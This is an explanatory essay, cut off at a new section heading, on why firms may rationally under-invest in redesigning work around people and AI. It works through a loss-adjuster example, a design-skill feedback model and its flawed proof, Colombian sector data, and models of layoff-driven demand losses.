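# The automation trap: why firms may rationally under-invest in redesigning work around people and machines

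## What an automation trap is and how to tell one from a sound decision

A firm is in an automation trap when it has replaced workers with technology and, as a result, can no longer profit from reorganising the work around people and machines together, even though it would earn more if it had already done so. The idea belongs to the economics of technology and work, and its recent versions mostly concern artificial intelligence (AI).

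From outside, a trapped firm is hard to tell from two other kinds of firm, because all three employ fewer people for the same output. The first kind automated because that was its best option, and it needs no remedy. The second profits from automating while its workers, its rivals or the public bear part of the loss. Economists treat this as social under-investment, meaning that the firm redesigns work less than would be best for everyone concerned. Such a firm has no reason of its own to change, so only different incentives will move it. A trapped firm, by contrast, would gain from help in getting out.

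### One office, two uses of the same machine

A hypothetical firm employs ten loss adjusters, who inspect damaged buildings and work out what an insurer should pay. Each costs the firm $80,000 a year. Together they finish 100 reports a year, and insurers pay $10,000 for each. The firm now buys an AI system that reads photographs of the damage and drafts the report.

Automation means a machine takes over a worker's task. Here the system drafts, six adjusters check and sign, and four leave. Augmentation means a machine makes a worker more productive at a task the worker still does, as when an adjuster uses the system to compare a crack with thousands of earlier ones before diagnosing it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make a similar distinction in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, using electricians as an example. An electric cable stripper speeds up the person laying the cable,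 while a cable-installing robot takes over the job. They classify technologies that create new tasks separately, such as fibre optics and ethernet networks, which required expertise electricians had not needed before. They consider only this class unambiguously good for workers.

Work redesign is broader than any of these. It means changing who does which task, who decides, and how people learn, so that a technology and the people using it produce more together. In the redesigned office, the system still drafts the reports, but all ten adjusters stay. They spend the freed hours on site, settle disputed points there without referring them upwards, and review the system's mistakes once a month. The reports hold up better in disputes, and insurers pay $15,000 for each. The gain comes from complementarity, which means that having more of one thing raises the return to another. Here, the drafting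 system and adjusters who can catch its errors are each worth more to an office that has the other.

| | Before | Automation | Work redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusters | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Reports a year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Payroll | $800,000 | $480,000 | $800,000 |
| Revenue less payroll | $200,000 | $520,000 | $700,000 |
| Hours of work per report | 200 | 120 | 200 |
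| Revenue per hour worked | $50 | $83 | $75 |

(The hours assume a 2,000-hour working year.) If the technology costs the same either way, automation adds $320,000 to yearly profit and redesign adds $500,000, although a redesigned report takes 80 more hours of work. Labour per unit of output measures only one cost and does not include what customers pay. Minimising it maximises profit only when the value of the output and all other costs are the same under both arrangements.

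Labour productivity, the usual statistic, does not help much here. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) defines it as value-added output divided by hours worked. Automation also ranks first on revenue per hour, a rough stand-in for that measure.

Redesign is the better choice only when it adds more value than automation saves in wages, which in this office means more than $3,200 a report. If insurers would pay only $2,500 extra, the firm should automate. The example also assumes that six people could not produce the better report. If they could, the firm would take both gains and still cut the other four jobs. A manager can be surer of the wage saving, which shows up in the next payroll, than of the $500,000, which depends on what insurers will agree to. Brynjolfsson emphasizes this asymmetry. Replacing a person with a machine in one known task gives a manager an easy before-and-after comparison,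 doesn't require understanding how tasks depend on one another, and cuts labor costs, the largest budget item in almost every company.

### Where the idea comes from

Acemoglu and his fellow economist Pascual Restrepo coined the term "so-so technologies" for technologies that displace workers without doing much for productivity or the quality of service. In *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Brown explains their reasoning that automation always displaces people from some tasks, but if it cuts costs enough, output grows and so does the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. A so-so technology displaces workers but produces little of this growth. Self-checkout kiosks and automated telephone menus are the standard examples.

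Acemoglu gave Brown four reasons why firms buy such things anyway. Some firms shift work onto customers, who scan their own groceries or hunt through a phone menu; an airline with few competitors can get away with that. Others gain slightly and ignore what displaced workers lose. Acemoglu (2021), in *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation*, treats this omission as a general bias towards too much automation. Some firms believe exaggerated claims about the technology. Tesla ran into delays and malfunctions when it tried to automate its California assembly plant fully, and its chief, Elon Musk, later admitted the mistake. Lastly, a firm may accept poor results now in order to collect data and learn, which can be sensible. A disappointing machine is therefore weak evidence of a trap, since it may reflect an error that the firm can correct or a burden that falls on customers or workers.

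Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" is a trap for people rather than for firms, and the firms that own the machines may be doing very well. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could imitate a human. Brynjolfsson worries that as machines become better substitutes for human labour, workers lose economic and political bargaining power, until those without power cannot improve their position.

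*From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) locates the automation trap within the firm, describing it as a "path-dependent equilibrium where firms rationally under-invest in human-centric design". In the paper's model, the way a firm organises work shapes its workers' skills, and those skills then determine which way of organising work is most profitable. In the same model, designing the workplace around automation maximises profit when most of the workforce does routine work that AI cannot augment, so telling every firm to do otherwise is bad advice.

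### Three tests of a trap

Path dependence means that what is profitable today depends on earlier choices, through the skills, equipment or habits they left behind. Suppose the adjusters' office automated five years ago. Four experienced people left, and the other six have been signing drafts ever since and are out of practice on site. The firm's contracts with insurers are for quick, cheap reports. To call this a trap, one has to show that a better position exists, that no profitable step leads to it, and that the firm's earlier choices are the reason.

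The better position has to be better for the firm itself, after it has paid for the people and the technology. In the office, the gain is $180,000 a year, the difference between the two right-hand columns. A comparable office that already works this way and earns more would be good evidence of such a gain, much stronger than a consultant's projection. A gain to society may not be a gain to the firm. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe firms whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere because production depends on what they know. Managers there may choose automation that lowers total productivity, as long as shareholders' larger share more than makes up for the lost output. Such a firm is not trapped, because its shareholders are better off with the automation.

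The cost of switching also matters. Suppose hiring, retraining, renegotiating contracts and a few years of mediocre reports would cost the office a total of $1.5 million. A gain of $180,000 a year would then be a 12 percent return, and a firm with a hurdle rate of 15 percent (the yearly return it demands before it approves an investment) would turn the project down. If switching cost $600,000, the return would be 30 percent, and an office that didn't switch would be making a mistake it could correct at any time. If the firm could retrain one adjuster at a time and profit each time, it would complete the switch gradually.

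Comparing an automated firm with a new one that faces the same wages, taxes, customers and technology shows whether history is keeping the old firm automated. If the new firm would choose redesign, the old firm's history explains the difference. If the new firm would automate too, the cause is something else, perhaps the tax code or customers who will not pay for better reports.

A decision is "rational" here if it brings the highest expected profit given what the managers know and the staff, equipment and contracts they have at the time. A series of such decisions is not necessarily the best one available, let alone good for anyone else.

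Whether a trapped firm wastes anything is harder to settle. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate harmless path dependence from the wasteful kind. A firm with old machinery will sensibly keep using it while its running cost per unit is lower than the full cost per unit of new machinery. That choice depends on what the firm bought in the past, but it isn't wasteful. Sometimes people find out later that another choice would have served them better, but nobody could have acted on knowledge that did not exist. Liebowitz and Margolis call a choice wasteful only if the error was "remediable", meaning that people could have recognised a feasible alternative as better, even after counting every cost of reaching it, and still did not adopt it. They think this is very difficult to demonstrate, because the costs of switching must be counted like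 any other costs.

By that standard the adjusters' office is right to stay where it is today, since the $1.5 million is a real cost. Whether the firm went wrong earlier depends on the original decision. If the drafting system was crude five years ago and redesign would have added only $200,000, automation was the correct choice and the firm was unlucky in what followed. If the managers could already see that redesign would add $500,000 and cut four jobs anyway, because their budget tracked only payroll, the error was avoidable. There might also be a cheaper way to switch now, such as a training scheme shared by several offices, that nobody has organised. A firm can therefore meet all three tests without having wasted anything, so the tests alone don't show that its position is inefficient.

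### Does the distinction belong to the technology?

Several economists doubt that one can sort technologies into automating and augmenting ones. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) write in *Do we want less automation?* that the two are "not polar opposites", because automating some tasks can augment workers elsewhere. They model this in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). A job consists of two tasks, and its output equals the smaller of the two tasks' outputs. One task needs a rare skill and anybody can do the other. Splitting the job between two people loses so much in coordination that firms hire only skilled workers, who do both. Once a machine performs the skilled task, firms can hire anyone for the other.

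An example that satisfies the model's conditions shows how much the machine's effect depends on which workers are available. Suppose one worker in three is skilled, splitting the job reduces output by 40 percent, and the machine costs a fifth of what is left. Employment in the trade then triples, and the income available for wages rises from at most 1 to 2.88. If the machine is the same but only the skilled workers are available, that income is 0.96, slightly less than the maximum they could have earned before.

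Taxis are the paper's clearest example. London drivers study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and digital maps now provide the same knowledge for free. Drivers' wages fell, but the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber alone.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy and can't be predicted from the technology itself. Fertiliser automates no farm task, yet it reduced the demand for farm labour because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Conversely, the adjusters' office could automate tasks without losing jobs. If cheaper reports led insurers to order 167 a year instead of 100, the automated office would need ten adjusters again. At the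 old price, it would even earn more than the redesigned office.

This seems right as an objection to certifying some AI systems as good for workers. It is a weaker objection to using the distinction to describe one firm's choice. Tadepalli grants that the distinction makes sense if the rest of the economy is held fixed, and for a single firm it nearly is, because ten adjusters cannot change the wages in their city or the number of houses that flood. The firm still has to estimate its own sales, including the chance of 67 more orders, and decide whether four people leave, who may overrule a draft, and whether anyone keeps practising on site.

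Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson come close to the same position when they compare two workplace apps. Empowerment Companion coaches cleaners through their tasks, while Amazon Flex hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the apps use nearly the same technology for different purposes, and they say they cannot tell which use will be more profitable. The adjusters' drafting system is likewise one product with two uses. Both versions of the office automate the drafting completely, which frees 8,000 hours a year. One version uses those hours to reduce payroll, and the other uses them to produce better reports.

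## A model of one firm whose past choices shape its workers' skills

Adjusters who only sign drafts get out of practice, and then it is no longer profitable to send them back on site. Espinal Maya models this loop in a single firm.

### How the design of work enters output

The firm in the model produces with physical capital, physical work (by people or robots) and mental work. Some of the mental work is routine. The rest needs judgement that AI can make more productive, and this part equals

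φ(D, W) × L × H × D

Here D is the amount of AI the firm runs and L is the number of workers in such jobs. H is their skill stock, meaning their ability to use judgement alongside the technology, and W describes how the firm has designed the work. The augmentation function φ is the factor by which AI multiplies what these people do. In an earlier version of the model φ depended on D alone, so two firms with the same AI and the same staff had to get the same results. With W in the formula they can differ. (Taken literally, a firm without any AI gets nothing from these workers, however good they are, because the formula multiplies by D. That does little harm when all the firms one compares already use AI.)

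W has five parts:

- Interface design: whether workers can see the reasons for a recommendation and override it.
- Decision authority: whether the person handling a case may act on the recommendation or must pass it to a supervisor.
- Task orchestration: how the firm divides a job between people and AI, and whether anybody still sees it through to the end.
- Learning loops: whether people review the system's errors and their corrections reach the system.
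- Psychosocial environment: stress, autonomy and surveillance.

The redesigned adjusters' office changes at least three of these: decision authority, task orchestration and learning loops.

Espinal Maya considers decision authority the bottleneck, partly because only 14 of the 120 papers in the accompanying literature review deal with it. The small number of papers is a reason to do more research, but it does not show that authority matters more than the other four.

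The function φ is the technology's potential multiplied by a design multiplier, g(W, H). The potential is 1 without AI and rises towards a ceiling as the firm adds more AI. The multiplier g is 1 for a workplace built around automation, below 1 for a worse design and above 1 for a better one. Improving any part of the design raises g, though by less each time. The whole argument depends on the assumption that an improvement raises g by more when H is higher. For example, the right to overrule a draft is worth more to an adjuster who can tell when the draft is wrong.

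### When better design pays

A profit-maximising firm improves each part of its design until the last improvement brings in only as much as it costs. For any one part, this happens when

price × marginal product of mental work × technology's potential × rise in g × L × H × D = marginal cost of the improvement

H raises the left-hand side both directly and by making the rise in g larger. If H is close to zero, so is the left-hand side, and the firm stops short even of the automation-centred design. If H is large, the firm goes beyond that design. Each of the five parts has its own threshold value of H between these extremes. The firm goes beyond automation on all five parts when H is above the highest threshold, and on none when H is below the lowest. The thresholds are lower when the design costs less to change, when the firm's output sells for more, or when the firm has more AI.

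The derivation leaves out a fall in the value of mental work. As skill H rises, the firm produces more mental work, and under the paper's assumption of diminishing returns, each additional unit is worth less. The threshold exists only if skill's direct effect outweighs this fall in value. That condition holds for the most common textbook production function, but the proof doesn't establish it.

A bigger problem is that every workplace meets the definition of "human-centric" design, including one where nobody may override anything. Espinal Maya calls a design human-centric if improving any of its five parts would raise φ, but also assumes that such improvements always raise φ, whatever the design. The theorem needs a different definition, and in practice uses one, in which a human-centric design goes further than the automation-centred benchmark on all five parts. That definition is workable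 and close to what work redesign means for the adjusters.

Two of the assumptions about g also contradict each other. The paper sets g at 1 for the automation-centred design and at a fixed lower value for the worst design, regardless of skill, so moving from the worst design to the automation-centred one brings the same gain for every workforce. But the complementarity assumption requires that gain to grow with skill. Dropping the fixed value for the worst design removes the contradiction and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged.

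### How design and skill feed each other

The threshold alone makes no trap, since a firm with unskilled workers might simply be right to automate. The trap comes from letting skill change over time. Espinal Maya uses two equations:

dW/dt = α × [W\*(H) − W]

dH/dt = β(W) × E − δ(W) × H

In the equation for W, the firm moves its design at speed α towards W\*(H), the design that earns the most with its workers' current skills. In the equation for H, skill grows at a rate that depends on educational investment E and on how much the work teaches (β), and a fraction δ of it decays each year. Better design raises β, because people practise and get feedback, and lowers δ. Skill stops changing when growth equals decay, at H = β(W) × E ÷ δ(W).

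If H is low, the firm picks an automation-centred design, its workers learn little and forget quickly, and H stays low. A firm that starts with a high H does the opposite and keeps it high. Espinal Maya concludes that there are two stable states, an "automation trap" and an "augmentation regime", with an unstable one between them. A firm exactly at the unstable state would stay there, but any small disturbance would move it towards one of the stable states.

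Some evidence supports the decay term. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who search the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. Their detection rate when working without AI fell from 28.4 percent before AI became routine to 22.4 percent afterwards. In Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new library gained little speed on average and became worse at reading and debugging code on their own. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, point out that the participants who stayed mentally engaged did better than those who delegated, though still worse than people without AI. This partly supports the idea that the design of the work matters as well as the presence of the machine. But these results concern what people can do unaided, and the model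 also requires that this ability raise the firm's profit.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm chooses between two designs, automation and redesigned work. Its workers' skill stock, H, ranges from 0 to 1. Under automation, H gains 0.05 and loses 25 percent of its current level each year, so it settles at 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2. Under redesign, H gains 0.16 and loses 20 percent each year, so it settles at 0.8.

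Automation earns the same profit whatever the workers' skill. Redesigned work earns 10H − 5 more than automation, in millions of dollars a year, where H is the skill stock. Redesign therefore earns more in the current year when H is above 0.5, the redesign threshold.

Two hypothetical firms face the same prices, wages and technology, and differ only in their histories. Both look only at this year's profit. The first has automated for a long time and has a skill stock of 0.2. Redesign would cost it $3 million this year, so it stays automated and its skill stock stays at 0.2. The second has worked the redesigned way for years and has a skill stock of 0.8. It earns $3 million a year more than the first, so it has no reason to change either.

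The trap exists only if the threshold is between 0.2 and 0.8, because only then can both positions last. If the threshold were 0.15, redesign would be profitable immediately, even for the automated firm, and every firm would end up with a skill stock of 0.8. If it were 0.9, redesign would lose money even for a firm with a skill stock of 0.8. That firm would rightly switch to automation, and its skill stock would fall to 0.2.

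Keeping up practice under automation can have the same effect as a low threshold. If the automated firm let its people do enough unaided work to gain 0.13 a year instead of 0.05, their skill would settle at 0.52, above the threshold of 0.5, and the firm would move to redesign on its own. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) reports a similar result for a population of AI users, where the model no longer has two stable states if people retain enough practice. The practice also costs money, and a firm that looks only at this year's profit would not pay for it.

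### Where the proof falls short

The example also reveals a gap in Espinal Maya's proof. The proof subtracts the current skill level, H, from the level at which skill would settle if the firm kept the design it chooses at H. Skill stays constant where this difference is zero. Espinal Maya describes a difference that starts positive, falls, rises around the threshold, and then only falls, eventually becoming negative. According to Espinal Maya, this shape guarantees at least three points where the difference is zero.

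The shape in the proof does not guarantee three steady states. In the example with a threshold of 0.15, the difference starts at 0.2 and falls to 0.05. It jumps to 0.65 when the firm switches to redesign and then falls, reaching zero only once, at 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, it reaches zero only at 0.2, because the later jump raises it only to −0.1. Both curves have the shape in the proof (smoothing the jump would not matter), but each has a single steady state. To get three, the difference must drop below zero before the rise and climb above zero during it. Whether that happens depends on numbers that the paper doesn't have.

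The rise is also poorly supported. It has to be steep, so W\* must respond strongly to skill over some middle range. Espinal Maya asserts that W\* accelerates there because design and skill are complements. But complementarity implies only that W\* increases with H. The increase could be slow and even, and then there would be one steady state and no trap.

The automation trap can happen in this model under particular conditions. The paper describes it as a general property of firms that use AI, which its mathematics does not show.

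### A firm that looks ahead

In both the paper and the example so far, the firm chooses the best design for its workers' current skills and ignores how that design will affect their skills later. This is odd for a rational firm, since firms build factories that lose money for years before they turn a profit, and a manager who knows that practice builds skill could treat a redesign as the same kind of investment.

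Suppose the automated firm with a skill stock of 0.2 switches to redesign and sticks with it. After t years its skill stock is 0.8 − 0.6e^(−0.2t), and its yearly gain over automation is 3 − 6e^(−0.2t) million dollars.

| Years after switching | Skill stock | Yearly gain over automation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.58 | +0.8 |
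| 10 | 0.72 | +2.2 |
| Long run | 0.80 | +3.0 |

The firm loses money for about three and a half years, $4.6 million in all, and earns it back by about eight years after the switch. Whether switching is worthwhile depends on the firm's hurdle rate, r. The net present value is the sum of all future gains and losses, with later ones discounted at that rate. In millions of dollars, it is 3/r − 6/(r + 0.2). At 10 percent this comes to 30 − 20, or $10 million in favour of switching. At 20 percent it is zero.

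Two other changes reduce the value to zero at a hurdle rate of 10 percent. The firm may keep only part of what better skills are worth, because it has to raise pay and some workers leave. Or further progress in AI may end the advantage of skilled workers after some years.

| Hurdle rate | Capture share | How long the advantage lasts | Net present value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | Permanently | +$10 million |
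| 20% | 100% | Permanently | 0 |
| 10% | 75% | Permanently | 0 |
| 10% | 100% | About 10 years | 0 |

There is no trap in the top row, because a profitable step exists. A firm that stays automated because it judges projects by this year's profit is making a mistake that its owners can correct.

A firm with a hurdle rate above 20 percent is in an automation trap. At 25 percent, switching would be worth −$1.3 million to the firm with a skill stock of 0.2 and +$0.9 million to a firm with a skill stock of 0.3. The less skilled firm would earn $3 million a year more if it already worked the redesigned way, so its history keeps it from switching. Whether this wastes money depends on why the firm requires 25 percent. If lenders demand that much from a firm like this one, it is right not to switch, and the outcome is not wasteful by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. If its capital costs 10 percent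 and the finance department adds the other 15 points out of habit, the shareholders are giving up $10 million.

Habits of this kind are common. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses rates that about 3,000 firms mentioned in conference calls with analysts, and finds that hurdle rates were on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. In the United States, the average gap between hurdle rates and firms' own estimates of their cost of capital grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a set of slides on the same data, quotes the software company Intuit, which in 2014 wanted a return of 15 percent and put its cost of capital at 9 or 9.5 percent. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the invented project would still be worth $2.9 million. An ordinary gap would therefore not trap this firm, although it would stop a firm with a slightly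 worse project.

If AI progress ends the advantage in less than about ten years, staying automated makes sense. If the advantage lasts only five years, switching would cost the firm $3.7 million, and others wouldn't gain enough to make up for it. Ten years is a long time to count on in a field that changes as fast as AI. Yet Espinal Maya's model excludes this case. In it, AI multiplies human skill and never makes it unnecessary, so more AI always raises the return to better design.

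Singh and colleagues handle this better by separating progress in capability, which is how good the AI's output is when it works, from progress in reliability, which is how often it works. In their model, the worker takes over when the AI fails. Higher reliability makes this backup less valuable, but it can also change how much people learn, because they build skill best with a system that mostly works and occasionally fails. A firm might therefore have most reason to keep people involved when reliability is neither very low nor very high.

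In the worked example, history still matters when the firm looks ahead, but over a smaller range of thresholds. A firm that considers only this year's profit can get stuck at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. A firm that also considers future profits, with a hurdle rate of 10 percent, gets stuck only if the threshold is between 0.6 and 0.8.

Caosun and Aral study the same question in a model where the decision-maker weighs all future output against the loss of skill. A worker who uses AI for half the work ends up with half of their potential skill. Even a fully informed decision-maker will sometimes accept this loss and lower output in the long run, because the gains come early and the losses late. That is a sound decision if the same person gets the gains and bears the losses, but a manager who expects to leave in three years bears only some of the losses. In one of the paper's numerical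 cases, such a manager uses AI for 26 percent of the work, while a worker with a ten-year career ahead would choose 14 percent. Caosun and Aral call it an "augmentation trap" when a worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than without any AI. This differs from an automation trap because the firm may be getting what it wants.

They also claim that workers with little skill can become completely dependent on AI while skilled ones reach their full potential, even when the decision-maker looks ahead. Their own example does not support this. An unskilled worker who relies entirely on AI produces 1.5 a year, which is worth 15 at the paper's discount rate of 10 percent. Without AI, the same worker would slowly learn to produce 5 a year, which is worth 25, so a decision-maker who looks ahead would not choose dependence. The split can occur, though, if the AI's own contribution is 4 instead of 2.5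 and the only choices are using it for everything or for nothing. Dependence is then worth 30 to the unskilled worker, compared with 25 without AI, while a fully skilled worker still does better without it, by 50 to 37.5.

Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, finds a similar threshold in a simulated economy where workers have careers of limited length. Workers who use AI heavily also produce poorer data for training it, a harm they ignore. A planner who took this harm into account would cut average AI use from 73 to 40 percent if workers entered the economy with varied skills. But even the planner would leave some low-skilled workers wholly dependent on AI, because they could not rebuild their skills before their careers ended. Part of the apparent trap therefore comes from how slowly people learn, and correcting incentives would not remove that part.

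### Who pays for the skill

The capture share, c, is the fraction of the value of skill growth that the firm keeps. It can be less than 100 percent because a firm does not own its workers' skills. In the example, redesign at the old skill level costs $3 million a year, which has a present value of −$30 million at a 10 percent discount rate. The growth in skill is worth $40 million, so the project is worth 40c − 30 million dollars to the firm and breaks even at c = 75 percent. At that share, the remaining $10 million goes to workers and to the firms that later hire them.

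If the share is any lower, the firm refuses even though everyone together would still gain $10 million, which is social under-investment. Between 50 and 75 percent, the firm is also in a trap, because it would earn more if it already had the skilled workforce. Below 50 percent, it would not earn more even with that workforce, so the loss falls entirely on others.

A high hurdle rate and an incomplete capture share together discourage redesign more than either does alone. A firm that keeps 85 percent of the skill gain would go ahead at a hurdle rate of 10 percent but refuse at 15 percent, and none of these figures is extreme.

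*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962), the classic analysis of who pays for skills, distinguishes general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful only to the firm that provides it. In a competitive labour market, any employer will pay a worker what their general skills are worth. The firm that trained the worker must match that wage or lose them, so it gets no return on the training. It will therefore provide general training only if the worker bears the cost, usually by accepting lower pay while learning.

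If all the skill in the example is general, the capture share is zero. By Becker's argument the redesign could still happen, because workers would gain $40 million and could give up $30 million in pay to cover the firm's cost. Every adjuster would take a pay cut for a few years in exchange for site visits and a better career. This seems unlikely in practice, because people have rent to pay, cannot easily borrow against future wages, and have no guarantee that the firm will let them use their judgement. Where changing jobs is difficult, a future employer also keeps some of the benefit, and neither the worker nor the present firm takes that into account.

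Many firms do pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, explain this by labour market frictions that compress wages, so that pay rises less with skill than output does. Their survey, *Beyond Becker* (1999), contrasts this with competitive markets, where firms never pay for general training. If better skills raise the firm's yearly revenue by $6 million and its payroll by $2 million, it keeps two thirds of the gain, even if every competitor could use the same skills. In the example two thirds would still be too little, so the fact that firms pay for some training does not show that they pay for enough.

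*Why Do Firms Train?*, by the same two economists, assumes that a worker's current employer knows more about the worker's ability than other employers do. This gives the employer some power over pay and a reason to train. The model can have two outcomes, one in which many workers quit and firms train little, and another in which few quit and firms train a lot. Low training can therefore sustain itself even if skills do not decay.

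The chance to provide specific training also gives an employer a reason to pay for general training, as *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) shows. For example, an adjuster's knowledge of the typical errors in one firm's drafting system is specific, because it is worth less elsewhere, while knowledge of damaged buildings is general, because it is useful at any firm. *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* (2004) argues that firms may pay for general training even without compressed wages, though compression makes them more willing.

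Espinal Maya gives three reasons why firms redesign too little: workers can leave, competitors copy good designs, and public health systems, rather than the firm, save money when workers are less stressed. All three are standard arguments for a subsidy. But Espinal Maya treats mobility more simply than the literature on training does, assuming that a firm loses the skill of workers who leave and keeps the full value of those who stay. This omits the higher pay that persuades workers to stay.

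Mobility can also work in the firm's favour. Singh and colleagues look at firms that cannot compete on pay, for instance because of fixed salary bands. Workers then prefer the employer whose jobs teach them more, so a firm can attract them by keeping them involved in the work. Mobility reduces investment in skill, as Becker's reasoning suggests, if workers respond only weakly to this, but it need not if they respond strongly. When the response is strong, the firm may put most effort into its better workers, whereas without mobility it would put most into the weakest, who have the most to learn. Using a single capture share leaves out this difference.

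### Sector data from Colombia

Espinal Maya supports the model with a survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturing establishments covering 2019 and 2020. The published tables contain only sector averages, and the regression uses the 44 sectors with figures on technology spending. The outcome is the share of firms in a sector that innovate. Technology investment per worker stands in for AI, and a management score from 0 to 1 stands in for the design of work. The score averages the shares of firms that track performance indicators, set production targets, pay bonuses and promote on merit.

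The main result is an interaction of 0.304 between the management score and the logarithm of technology investment, with a standard error of 0.103. Technology spending is associated with more innovation in sectors with better management, and chance would rarely produce a pattern this clear. For the 18 service sectors, the interaction is 0.132 with a standard error of 0.213, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

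In the manufacturing regression, technology has an effect of about zero at the average management score of 0.504, where the interaction with management cancels the coefficient of −0.152 on technology alone. Espinal Maya misreads this result as a 30 percent larger effect of the same technology where management is good. Twice the technology spending goes with an innovation share about 2.8 percentage points higher in the best-managed quarter of sectors and about 2.7 points lower in the worst-managed quarter. Badly managed firms may waste their technology budgets, or struggling sectors may spend more to catch up, but the regression cannot separate these explanations.

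Even a strong link between management and technology would be little evidence of a trap. The model's central assumption is that design and *skill* reinforce each other, but the regression has no term for their interaction. Education appears only on its own, with a coefficient indistinguishable from zero in manufacturing. Targets and bonuses are also a poor measure of whether workers may overrule a machine, since a highly automated firm can have many of both. The regression's outcome is innovation, whereas a trap concerns profit, and the data predate the spread of generative AI. Espinal Maya acknowledges most of these limits, including that data from one period cannot show firms moving towards two different states.

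The paper's one hint of the required curvature is that innovation in manufacturing is 2.2 times as common in the best-managed quarter of sectors as in the worst, which Espinal Maya considers consistent with gains that accelerate as management improves. But from the worst-managed quarter to the best, the innovation share rises from 16.8 to 24.9, 29.9 and 36.9 percent, which is roughly the same increase for each extra point of management score. A straight line fits these figures well and gives no particular reason to expect two stable states.

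Skill is also hard to measure. A companion paper, *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), estimates H by having a language model score 18,796 descriptions of job tasks for how much AI could help with them. Every loss adjuster therefore gets the same score, even one who has not inspected a building for five years. Such an index may show which occupations AI could augment, but it cannot detect skills decaying from lack of practice. To test the trap, researchers would need to measure what workers can do, follow the same firms over several years, and see whether firms with similar prospects but different starting skills diverge.

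## Models in which firms' choices affect one another

In Espinal Maya's model, a firm's sales do not depend on other firms' staffing decisions. This is roughly true when one small office lays off four adjusters, because they account for a tiny share of any firm's sales. But if employers everywhere lay off four in ten workers, each firm starts to lose customers because of the others' layoffs. There may also be nobody training the experienced workers that firms hope to hire later. Models published in 2026 address both effects, and in them even a patient, well-informed firm can automate too much from everyone's standpoint.

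### Ten firms that share a loss

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a sector of identical firms whose workers spend part of their wages on the sector's own products. A firm that hands a task to AI saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker who did the task usually earns less and buys less. The demand externality is the sales that other firms lose as a result.

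Suppose there are ten firms. Automating saves a firm 30, but its former workers then spend less, which cuts the sector's sales by 50. All ten firms share sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only 5 of the 50 and comes out 25 ahead. The other nine lose 5 each, so the ten together are 20 worse off. Since every firm faces the same incentive, all ten automate. Each then saves 30, loses 50 in sales, and ends up 20 worse off than before.

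When the other nine firms automate, a firm that keeps its workers loses 45 and one that automates loses 20. Automating leaves a firm 25 better off whatever the others do, so it is a dominant strategy. Even a manager who foresees the whole sequence does best by automating.

Competition makes this worse. With only two firms in the sector, each would bear 25 of the lost sales and gain 5 by automating. A monopolist would bear all 50 and keep its workers. An agreement to hold back would have to cover most of the sector. Seven firms deciding together would lose 35 in sales for every 30 saved, but six would lose only 30, the same as the saving. Even among the seven, each could gain 25 by breaking the agreement, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that rivals cannot easily observe how much a firm has automated.

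In the full model some tasks are harder to automate than others, so firms stop somewhere short of automating everything:

share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

share that would maximise the firms' joint profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the sales lost per task, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the work rises. To get ℓ, multiply the wage by the fraction of it that displaced workers do not recover, then by the fraction of income that workers spend in the sector. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, and workers spend half their income in the sector. The saving is then 70 percent of the wage, and the lost sales are 35 percent. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would maximise their joint profit.

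In this illustration, the firms gain from automating the easier tasks and lose only by going too far. The ten-firm example, in which they lose from the start, holds only if AI is expensive. For example, it holds if the wage is 100, AI costs 70, and displaced workers would have spent half their wages in the sector and find no other income. If AI cost 20 instead, each firm would save 80 and lose 50, so all ten would be 30 better off. If displaced workers instead moved into better-paid jobs, each firm's automation would bring customers to its rivals, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this will happen soon, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

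They have also qualified their claims. In the March 2026 version, they say without reservation that falling wages cannot eliminate the excess and that firms in competitive markets automate at twice the efficient rate. In the June version, they limit the factor of two to cases where integrating AI is costly enough that firms don't automate everything. They also accept that the excess would disappear if wages fell to the cost of AI, although workers would then be poor, and say the result identifies "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis".

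This is social under-investment in which the firms harm one another as well as their workers. Despite the paper's title, they are not in an automation trap in the sense used for the loss adjusters, because their past does not affect their decision and a newly founded firm would automate too.

### A city where teams pay only if others keep theirs

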